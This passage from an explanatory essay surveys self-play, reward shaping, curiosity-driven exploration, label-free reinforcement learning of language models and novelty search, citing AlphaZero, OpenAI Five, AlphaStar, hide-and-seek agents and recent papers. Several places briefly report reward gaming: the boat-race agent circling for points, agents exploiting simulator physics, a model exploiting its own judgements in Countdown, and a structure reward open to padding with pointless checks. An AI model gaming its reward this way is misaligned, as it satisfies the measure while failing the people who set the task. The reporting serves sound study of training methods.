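3. **Record the result.** The rules give a score z of +1, 0 or −1.
4. **Retrain.** Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty for large parameters. The next games use the updated network.

The first term corrects the network's forecast of the result. If the network predicted +0.6, the error is 2.56 if the player lost and 0.16 if the player won. The second term moves the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, which usually chooses better moves because it looks ahead. The network therefore gets a target for every move, although the rules score only the final position. This resembles on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is the same network combined with search.

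AlphaZero uses the rules of the game both to score finished games and to compute exactly which position each move leads to. A negotiator may know precisely what counts as a good deal but be unable to compute how the other side will reply, so an exact objective alone would not make AlphaZero's method work in negotiation.

In the 2017 experiments, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after 4 hours of training, and Elmo, a leading shogi program, in under 2. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) summarised the final evaluation, which gave similar overtaking times for both games. The full training runs took about 9 hours for chess and 12 for shogi. AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, and won 91.2% of its games against Elmo.

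The two reports differ on how quickly AlphaZero learned Go. In the first, it took 8 hours to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. In the second, it took 30 hours, and the full training run lasted 13 days. The gain was rapid by either figure, but Yudkowsky's remark that AlphaZero needed less than a day to surpass human knowledge of Go fits only the first.

DeepMind's 2017 chess run was fast in elapsed time, but it took 44 million games, which a person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. An equally exact rule could not produce the same speed if each attempt took a week in a laboratory.

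AlphaZero had an exact objective, winning, but nobody gave it an opening, a strategy or a style of play. During training it found and regularly played each of the 12 most common openings in human chess games. It also sacrificed pieces early for advantages that appeared only much later, which surprised strong players.

The resulting skill was narrow, however. AlphaZero's method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network needed its own exact rule for winning. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. This fits premise 3, that ability gained under one sharp objective does not transfer far to other tasks.

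### A longer game with a hand-made reward

Self-play becomes harder when the result comes after thousands of decisions. In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In a typical game of about 45 minutes, the program OpenAI Five went through some 20,000 steps, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain that they wanted the program to win but trained it on a reward they built from their knowledge of the game. The program received 5 points for winning, 6 for destroying an enemy barracks and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 when a hero died. The team modelled these bonuses loosely on potentials, but the theorem that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal strategy unchanged does not cover them. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which used a similar reward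 for a simpler strategy game, warns that with such bonuses a program can earn more by doing other useful things than by winning outright.

OpenAI Five avoided the failure of the program that circled in the boat race, probably in part because the team subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's own. If both sides collected gold and put off the fight, their gains would largely cancel out.

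Berner and colleagues also ran a small test in which the program's reward depended only on whether it won or lost. It learned much more slowly but still reached a skill rating of 155. On that scale, random play rates 0, a hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat the world champions 254. The bonuses sped up learning but were not needed for competent play, even in such long games.

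The full system trained for ten months, beat the champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. It played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts bought its equipment. Changes to the program and the game took up much of the ten months. When the team started again with the final design, two months of training produced a version that beat the original in more than 98% of games.

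### Why beating yourself may not be progress

A rule for winning compares two players in one match. It does not measure how good either is against everyone else, so self-play can cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a program always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. Its next version learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats the one before it in every game, but the fourth is identical to the first.

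One remedy is to train against a mixture of all earlier versions. If the mixture contains rock, paper and scissors equally, no choice wins more often than it loses, so the program gains nothing by switching. OpenAI Five partly did this, playing 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones.

Cycles occur in Go as well as in children's games. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their proof, two players use their first stones to signal which strategy each is following, then look up in a table which of them should win. The other player deliberately loses. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, it can contain an enormous cycle.

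Such strategies are absurd, which helps explain why self-play worked in Go anyway. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in a cycle. There are many of these strategies at middling levels and few near the top, where skill mostly decides the result. The researchers found this shape in all nine games they examined. They also proved that training against a group of past players keeps making progress if the group is large enough to cover the cycle at its weakest level and each new player beats the whole group.

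StarCraft II, a war game in which players build armies of different units, has many such circles. Neither simple self-play nor mixtures of past versions were enough to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the league of opponents that DeepMind used instead. Main agents tried to beat everyone in the league. Main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Over 44 days, the league produced almost 900 distinct players.

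AlphaStar also needed human games. At each step it had about 10²⁶ possible actions, and it had to make thousands of choices before it learned who had won. A program that has become good with ground troops will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the long sequence of actions that makes aircraft worthwhile. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) concludes that without prior knowledge there was "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies.

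The researchers first trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games, which alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. During self-play they penalised it for straying from this imitation, and in some games they rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game. The final version ranked above 99.8% of players. StarCraft's rule for winning is as exact as Go's, so AlphaStar needed human games because good strategies were harder to find.

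### Tools that nobody asked for

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI and Google Brain used hide-and-seek to test how much a simple rule can produce. They placed small teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. After a preparation period, the hiders received +1 at each step if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for straying too far from the arena and received no reward for touching objects.

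The agents first learned to chase and run away. After about 25 million games, hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. About 75 million games later, seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and within another 10 million, hiders were moving the ramps away and locking them before the search began.

The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The simulation let agents propel themselves even when they were off the ground, so an agent could move a box by gripping it while standing on top. The hiders responded by locking every box.

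The reward was precisely defined for hiding but did not cover tool use. Agents learned to use tools because it helped them win, and each new strategy gave the other team a reason to find a counter. An ability can therefore develop without its own objective if it helps achieve another one. This is the best evidence from self-play that an exact objective can be much narrower than the abilities it produces.

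The arena still limited the range, since it contained boxes and ramps but nothing to read or trade. When the researchers varied the arenas less, fewer of the stages appeared. Training with the smallest batches of experience failed altogether. Practice at hide-and-seek gave agents a head start on several separate tests of skills such as navigation and construction, but Baker and colleagues call the differences "not drastic".

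### Language models that set their own problems

In chess, the opponent's moves create the problems and the rules decide the winner. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses the same setup to train language models on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and reports that their reasoning improved. But a model practising mathematics or programming has no opponent, so something else has to choose its problems.

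In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes problems and tries to solve them. To propose a problem, it writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The model then attempts one of three kinds of problem. If the program doubles a number and adds one, the model may have to work out the output for 3, find an input that gives 7, or write the program itself from some examples and a description. The computer checks each answer by running code.

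The computer also filters the problems. It rejects programs that crash, call certain risky functions, or give different outputs when run twice. The proposer's reward depends on the fraction s of attempts in which the model solves the problem:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a problem the model solves once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one it solves half the time. It receives nothing for problems the model always or never solves. The formula thus works like a well-matched opponent, though it gives higher rewards for harder problems than for those the model solves half the time, whose results are the most informative.

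A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for code raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 without practising on any human-written problems. It scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-written problems. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 46.7, so the advantage over ordinary training is smaller than the ten-point gain suggests.

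The gains depended heavily on the starting model. Qwen code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The smallest seemed to level off on problems like those it practised, while the larger two were still improving after 200 updates. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-written problems. "Zero data" refers only to the reinforcement learning, since all these models had already learned from human text.

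Researchers have since adapted the method to other kinds of work:

- In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer writes questions with checkable answers for an agent that searches for information. The agent matched or outperformed strong systems trained on human-made questions.
- *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a coder between proposer and solver. The coder writes programs that draw images, and the solver answers questions about them. This improved visual reasoning on a range of tests without any starting images.
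- *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains one model to write optimisation problems, such as might arise in planning deliveries, together with code for solving them. The model then sees only the description in words and has to reconstruct the formulation and the code.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reviews several self-play methods, including Absolute Zero and Dr. Zero, and finds that they improve quickly but become unstable and collapse after a few rounds. The proposer increasingly generates problems that are trivial or impossible to solve.

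Absolute Zero shows why an exact check on answers may not prevent this. The proposer is meant to write problems that will improve the model, but no definite rule identifies such problems, so its reward depends on the solver's success rate instead. A program that scrambles a number through 20 rounds of arithmetic would pass every filter and earn the proposer a high reward, but practising on it would teach the solver little. By the definition used here, the solver has a sharp objective and the proposer has a loose one. Chess doesn't need a separate rule for choosing useful problems, because an opponent trying to win will look for weaknesses that matter to the game.

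### When the model checks itself

R-Zero, another system from 2025, uses no outside check on answers. One copy of a model, the challenger, sets problems at the edge of what another copy, the solver, can do. The solver attempts each problem several times, and its most common answer counts as correct.

Voting helps only if the solver is usually right. Suppose it has two candidate answers to a problem and chooses the right one 60% of the time. The majority of nine attempts will then be right about 73% of the time. If it chooses the right one only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, and training on the majority answer can make the model more consistent while reinforcing its mistake. This problem is most serious at the edge of the solver's ability, where the challenger looks for problems to pose.

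Absolute Zero and R-Zero differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to isolate the effect of the checker. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) ran a controlled comparison in which a proposer wrote small programs and a solver predicted their output. It varied whether program execution or the model's own judgement determined the solver's reward, which of the two determined the proposer's reward, and whether a filter admitted only programs that had passed an execution check. It tested seven combinations in Python and seven in a tiny artificial language, where code the model had seen before could not help.

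When the filter was removed, training collapsed and never recovered under every reward setup tested. It collapsed faster when the proposer's reward was based on true answers but the solver's reward was based on the solver's own judgement. A plausible explanation is that this proposer gets the most reward for finding problems the solver gets wrong, while the solver is rewarded for agreeing with itself and not for correcting its answers.

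*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes more broadly that self-play needs both a filter on its problems and a reward tied to something outside the model, and that it collapses by default without either. The survey also describes attempts to replace self-judgement with evaluation by separate groups of models that develop side by side. These groups resemble AlphaStar's league, but StarCraft's rules settled every league match, whereas groups of models can share the same mistakes.

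### Whether self-play removes the need for an exact objective

Self-play can work without human examples, as AlphaZero did for board games, but it has still needed an exact objective. In every strong result here, game rules or running code determined success, and the learner could not influence that check. When experiments weakened this outside check, training became less stable or collapsed.

Self-play reduces the need for human data but doesn't eliminate it. AlphaStar needed recorded games to find good strategies, and the language models needed pretraining before they could write a usable problem. The survey also describes SPIN, a method that trains a language model against its own previous version, with human-written text as the standard. SPIN provably converges on the distribution of that text, so the human data limits how good the model can get. AlphaZero could surpass the best human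 players because it was judged by whether it won.

These results support the "yes" side less than they might seem to, because a model's own vote is an especially weak loose objective. Human readers who disagree about a story still know things the model does not, so they can correct mistakes that a vote among the model's own answers would repeat. The collapse experiments are therefore weak evidence about what training on human judgements can achieve.

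Self-play can supply evenly matched opponents in almost any domain, but many domains lack exact rules for winning. Two copies of a model could argue opposite sides of a legal case a million times overnight and stay evenly matched. Someone would still have to decide who had won, and the copies would get better at whatever persuaded that judge.

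## Learning by prediction and curiosity, with no task given

Self-play needs a rule for who won. Other training objectives, such as the error in predicting the next word or the novelty of what a robot has just seen, are just as exact but have no winner and name no task. We can use them to test premise 2, the claim that only a sharply specified objective gives feedback rich enough for fast improvement. A prediction loss specifies arithmetic and navigation only loosely, so if training on it improves those abilities anyway, the premise is too strong.

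### How predicting text builds other skills

A language model's training text might include the sentence "The train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes, so it arrives at 16:15." A model that has learned the format of timetables but cannot add might spread its probability for the arrival minutes evenly over 60 values, for a loss of ln 60, or about 4.1. A model that can add might give the right value a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. Learning arithmetic therefore lowers the loss, even though no one set it as a task. On other text, the loss falls if the model learns French, the rules of chess, or what a jealous character is likely to do next. Minimizing this one loss trains every skill that helps predict some part of the text.

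The same example shows how training on prediction can leave rarely needed skills unlearned. If one token in 100,000 depends on adding times, learning to add them lowers the average loss by only 0.00004, so the skill has little influence on training. The model is also trained to predict what people wrote, whether or not it is correct, so where most writers make a mistake, the model with the lowest loss predicts the mistake.

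Prediction can also build a skill without making it usable. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and gave each 500 updates of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Rewards for correct answers raised the score of the version pretrained on 34 billion tokens by an average of 0.4 percentage points. The version pretrained on 3,896 billion tokens solved only 2.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning, but the same rewards raised its score by 79.5 points. The score before reinforcement learning did not reliably show what the model had learned. Two versions that both began at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

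The exact reward produced the visible jump, but only because pretraining on trillions of tokens of web text had prepared the model. Pretraining thus gave rich feedback about a skill that its objective does not specify, which contradicts premise 2 as worded. A weaker version of the premise could still hold, because pretraining alone did not bring the skill into use.

### Four rewards for curiosity

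A language model trains on existing text, but an agent in a game has to find its own data. Researchers have proposed several intrinsic rewards to encourage this.

The most common is prediction error. The agent sees xₜ, takes action aₜ and then sees xₜ₊₁. A network f predicts a summary φ of the next observation, and the reward is the squared error:

r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖².

Random network distillation (RND) avoids predicting the future. Engineers fix a network g with random parameters, which turns each observation into an arbitrary list of numbers, and train a second network ĝ to reproduce the list. The reward is

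r = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖².

The second network has practised on familiar observations, so its error is large mainly for new ones.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, proposed in 1991 to reward learning progress instead. If L is the predictor's error on some data, the reward is how much an update reduces it:

r = L(before the update) − L(after the update).

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action A can carry about the next state S′:

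E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where the maximum is over ways of choosing actions. Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions. In the open, its moves lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave it where it is. Only three outcomes remain, and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

These rewards differ most when the world contains noise. If pressing a button switches a television to one of 32 channels at random, even a perfect predictor can give each channel a probability of only 1/32. An agent rewarded for surprise, measured as −log₂ of that probability, receives 5 bits for every press, no matter how often it has pressed before, and almost nothing for a corridor it has already explored. It therefore gets the most reward by staying in front of the television. Researchers call this the noisy-television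 problem.

Rewarding learning progress avoids the trap in principle, because the prediction error is 5 bits both before and after an update, so there is no progress to reward. Empowerment doesn't reward the channels either, because the agent cannot choose among them. The RND bonus fades once the 32 pictures are familiar, although a screen showing endless fresh static could keep it high. The other two remedies also have drawbacks, since measuring progress means subtracting one noisy error from another, and computing empowerment exactly means considering every way of acting.

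### Games without a score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor a signal that a game had ended. Withholding the end-of-game signal matters because an agent rewarded only for staying alive can score highly in Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball.

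Curious agents outscored agents acting at random in 75% of the Atari games when the summary φ came from a network trained to recognise the effects of actions, and in 70% when it came from an untrained random network. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

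In Breakout, each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated pattern, so curiosity leads an agent to hit more of them. Curiosity also discourages losing, which returns the agent to an opening screen it can already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers place new things where they want players to go. On this account, curiosity led agents toward the designers' goals because the designers had built those goals into the environment. But the curious agents sometimes did even worse than random play, as in Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

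Their maze experiment shows more clearly what curiosity adds. The maze had nine rooms and gave a reward only for reaching the farthest one. An agent trained on that reward alone never found it, but agents with curiosity added typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a randomly changing television in the maze, with a button to change the channel. Agents learned far more slowly, though some eventually reached the goal reliably.

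Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration because a player has to cross a room of ladders, ropes and a rolling skull to fetch a key before scoring any points. DeepMind's first widely known Atari program scored zero. In late 2018, an agent trained on both the score and an RND bonus averaged about 8,200 points and occasionally finished the first level. An average human player scores about 4,750.

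Go-Explore, published by researchers at Uber in 2019, addressed the problem that such bonuses can fade before the agent has followed up a promising place. In its first stage, it kept an archive of places, treating screens that looked alike at very low resolution as the same place. It repeatedly picked an entry, restored the game to that moment, acted at random from there, and stored anything new. In the second stage, it trained a network to reproduce the best routes reliably when the game varied. It averaged over 43,000 points, and over 650,000 with some hand-coded knowledge of the game. The first stage depended on restoring saved games, and a laboratory or a negotiation can't be restored in this way. Go-Explore also used the score to choose between routes, so it was not learning without a task.

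Later systems mostly combined curiosity with the score. DeepMind's Agent57 did so in 2020 and beat a human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) also tested exploration without the score, counting the rooms its agent entered in Montezuma's Revenge. The Atari work is good evidence that curiosity can help an agent find rewards it would otherwise miss. It is much weaker evidence that curiosity alone produces wide-ranging ability, since each agent could learn only what its game contained.

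### Exploring before the reward is known

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how much experience a learner needs when it explores with no task. The learner's world has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. In the first phase, the learner acts and records what happens but receives no reward. In the second, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function, possibly chosen to be difficult, and has to compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

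Ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers of episodes needed are:

| Setting | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Reward known from the start | S A H² / ε² |
| Reward revealed afterwards, lower bound | S² A H² / ε² |
| Reward revealed afterwards, Jin and colleagues' method | S² A H⁵ / ε² |

A learner that doesn't know the reward therefore needs about S times as many episodes. If it knew the reward, it would only need a good estimate of each action's value, but to be ready for any reward it must learn where each action leads, which can mean estimating S probabilities instead of one value. In a maze with 1,000 positions, that means about 1,000 times as many episodes. The learner can then use the same data for every reward, so exploring first takes fewer episodes overall, very roughly, once there are more than 1,000 tasks to learn.

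*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) raises the lower bound to S² A H³ / ε² for worlds whose rules can change from step to step, which matches the best earlier methods. The paper also shows that if the eventual reward will come from a list whose length grows only polynomially with S, A and H, the main term in the amount of data needed falls by a factor of S, to S A H³ / ε². A learner that knows roughly which tasks might come up can therefore explore with almost as little data as one that knows the task.

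The exploration method of Jin and colleagues creates S × H exact tasks for the learner to practise, one for each pair of state and step, although the final task is not given. Each task has a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and the method trains policies to collect it. It then gathers data by running a random mixture of all these policies. The data cover every state that a policy could reach with a reasonable chance, and this kind of coverage makes it possible to learn from end-of-episode totals.

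The guarantee assumes a finite list of states that the learner can recognise and visit repeatedly. In the task of 20 yes-or-no choices, each state has to include the choices made so far, so there are about two million states. Exploring them all takes about as much work as blind guessing, and real environments have far more states than this task.

Some later bounds grow with the number of features needed to describe the world, d, instead of the number of states, S. The lower bound in *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) is one example, but it assumes the learner is given the features. An agent with a camera has to discover them, and *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (2023) proves that having to do so multiplies the number of samples needed by at least the number of actions, up to a constant.

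The theorem shows that learning how a world works does not require a task, and that this learning stays manageable in small worlds. But it also assumes that an exact reward eventually arrives, so it does not help with a task like writing a good story, for which such a reward may never arrive.

### Rewards from a model's own outputs

Curiosity rewards surprise. Most rewards that language models compute from their own outputs do the opposite and reward the absence of surprise. One confidence reward is the average log-probability that the model π gave to the n tokens of its own answer y:

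r = (1/n) Σ log π(yₜ | the text so far).

Majority voting, R-Zero's method, rewards agreement with the most common answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that such rewards sharpen whatever preference the model starts with. Suppose the most common answer has probability p, and a penalty of strength β discourages the model from moving far in one round. If the round runs to its optimum, the new probability is

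p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Actual training moves in the same direction, but only part of the way in each round.

In their experiments, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes worked as well as or better than training on the true answers. Then the model's answers to the same problem became more consistent while its accuracy fell. Tuning delayed the collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 updates. Rewards for confidence failed in other ways. When the reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, the model's answers became too brief, because longer answers have smaller products. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.35, while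 a hundred give 0.00003. When the reward was for low average uncertainty, the answers became repetitive.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model kept its initial answer and became more confident in it. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

A third kind of reward looks at how the reasoning is organised. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, split a model's reasoning into steps, and group similar steps into kinds such as planning, calculating or checking. They then draw a network with a link between two kinds whenever one directly follows the other. The reward is

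r = C/2 + 1/(1 + L),

where C measures how often the neighbours of a kind are linked to each other and L is the average number of links between two kinds. If a model plans, calculates, checks and stops, the network is a chain with C = 0 and L = 4/3, and the reward is 0.43. If it also returns from checking to planning, all three kinds are linked, and the reward is 1.

This reward, which doesn't use correct answers, raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four mathematics tests from 64.5 to 72.2. Training on correct answers raised it to 71.7. On WildBench, a set of open-ended requests from real users, the reward raised the model's score from 29.9 to 40.3, while training on preference labels raised it only to 30.3. If this result holds up, it is strong evidence against premise 2, because an exact formula about the shape of reasoning improved work that has no exact standard.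 However, automated judges scored the open-ended answers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such scores vary from judge to judge. They also note that a model could learn to exploit the reward, presumably in ways such as adding pointless checks to create more links.

### How training on wrong votes can help

When He and colleagues trained a model on its own majority-vote answers to 32 problems, chosen because those answers were wrong, it improved on two competition tests. This suggests that training on majority votes does more than make a model surer of each answer, since that alone should have done harm.

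Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of problems. Every update changes parameters that all problems share, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Correct labels push the parameters in a common direction, while the effects of wrong votes differ in direction from problem to problem and mostly cancel. Across five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed the same way as the update from true answers, within measurement error.

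The explanation predicts that the pattern of errors matters more than their number, and it does. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 30% of the true rewards at random, the direction of the update hardly changed. When they instead flipped 20% by penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the update and the true direction (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) fell to 0.29. With about 31% flipped this way, the update pointed slightly away from the true direction.

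Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found the same pattern in a survey of 58 studies. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at rate ρ⁻, and the errors are random, they shrink the useful signal by a factor of

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

In one study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, so J was only 0.2. A Qwen model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped. These experiments add random noise to an exact rule, whereas the errors of a vague standard may well follow a pattern, such as favoring long answers.

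Shared errors may also explain why majority voting eventually fails. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) argues that any change that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for one format or value, is rewarded on every problem at once. In its experiments, removing this shared direction prevented collapse, restoring it brought collapse back, and larger training sets made collapse worse. Earlier, He and colleagues found that training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 updates, while training on 512 or more did not. Wilson and colleagues saw a hint of the same process over nine updates, as errors from voting accumulated slightly faster than chance would predict. Errors that cancel within a batch can still leave a small common part, which builds up over hundreds of updates.

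### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. The gain from random rewards is surprising because, if a fair coin decides the reward, right and wrong answers are each rewarded half the time, so J = 0 and a model should learn nothing.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards* credits clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. It argues that the limit is lopsided and strengthens habits the model already has. One such habit was writing code while reasoning, although nothing ran the code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90% under uninformative rewards,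 and code was associated with higher accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping and attributes the gains to the model's starting accuracy, since a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that might be rewarded by chance.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that the Qwen models may have seen the test problems during pretraining. Random rewards gave a Llama model little benefit or made it worse. The paper also found that Qwen's official chat format sharply lowered the base model's scores, and that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the scores it got without the format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it assumes that the questions a model newly gets right were leaked, which is part of what it needs to prove.

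Memorised test questions cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues found large gains on newly generated problems. They compared OLMo-2 after ordinary pretraining with a later version trained on 5 billion more tokens of carefully chosen text, some of it aimed at particular tasks. Both versions then trained on the same stored answers with the same coin-toss rewards, so any difference in their gains came from the models. When the later version had generated the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average, while the earlier version gained 2.9.

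In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with strings of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, training with random rewards raised a model's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contains no mathematics, so it must have triggered behaviour the model already had.

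The gains are also erratic. In the most favourable case, eight runs from the same model gained an average of 26.8 points, but most of that gain came from four runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across 12 versions from the later stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Identifying the successful runs would require an answer key, so the best results overstate what training without labels can achieve.

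### Whether the gains are new ability

Mao and colleagues prove that rewarding answers by coin toss gives a model no information about which answers are right. Any improvement must therefore come from the model's earlier training and the prompts. Rewarding the majority answer does provide information, but only from the model's own answers, and most of the evidence suggests that this too brings out what the model learned in pretraining.

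Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 updates, once with votes and once with true answers. Accuracy on single attempts at MATH-500 rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts rose by 2.6 points with votes and 9.9 with true answers. Voting mostly taught the model to give its most common answer on the first try, while true answers changed more of its most common answers. But after training with votes, the most common answer also became correct on 13 of 66 hard problems where it had been wrong, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

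The mathematics results in *SARL* fit this reading. The average score was 71.1 with majority voting as the reward, 71.5 with low uncertainty, 71.7 with true answers and 72.2 with structure. These very different rewards probably gave similar scores because they brought out the same ability. A simpler method might bring out some of it too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

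Unlike these rewards, pretraining and curiosity give the model information it does not yet have, from text or from a game. Some newer methods try to bring such information into reinforcement learning without labels. RPT, for example, rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of ordinary text, so the correct answers come from the text itself.

A model's own judgement can also be more useful when checking is easier than solving. A study by He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote solutions and then judged them. About 200 updates in, its judgements became less accurate as it began to exploit them, but they recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. For a version already trained to follow instructions, that share rose from just above 60% to more than 80%. A model that can do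 arithmetic can check any Countdown solution by calculating the result, but it can't check its own stories that way.

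## Search that rewards novelty instead of a target

The curious agents in Montezuma's Revenge still had a score to find. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, computer scientists who work on artificial evolution, go further and argue that measuring progress towards an ambitious goal can keep a search from reaching it. If so, premise 2 is sometimes backwards, because a search with an exact measure of progress would do worse than one without.

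### How an objective can point the wrong way

Lehman and Stanley work with evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, give each one a score called its fitness, and fill the next generation with altered copies of the best. Fitness usually measures how close a candidate came to the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates the danger of scoring this way with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, they first have to push their fingers further in. A program that kept only the attempts in which the fingers moved outwards would discard the move that works.

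When a goal is modest, the intermediate results that lead to it, called stepping stones, resemble the goal. For example, a robot that walks three metres is a good starting point for one that walks four. The stepping stones to an ambitious goal may look nothing like it. Vacuum tubes made the first electronic computers possible, but the engineers who invented them were working on radio. A committee funding the projects that most resembled a computer would have chosen better mechanical calculators. People know less about the route to a more distant goal, and *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes that more ambitious objectives therefore give less informative guidance.

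Unlike a sparse reward, which leaves a learner without information, a deceptive reward gives information at every attempt but steers the search away from the solution. The highest-scoring policy is still the one the designers want, but the search has to go through lower-scoring attempts to reach it. In the boat race, by contrast, the extra points made circling the highest-scoring policy.

### Novelty search in a maze

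Novelty search leaves out the fitness score and works as follows:

1. The program creates a population of candidates and runs each one.
2. It describes each run by a few numbers, called the candidate's behaviour.
3. It scores each candidate x by the average distance from its behaviour to the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ, in the current population and an archive of earlier candidates: ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ).
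4. It adds a candidate to the archive if this score exceeds a threshold.
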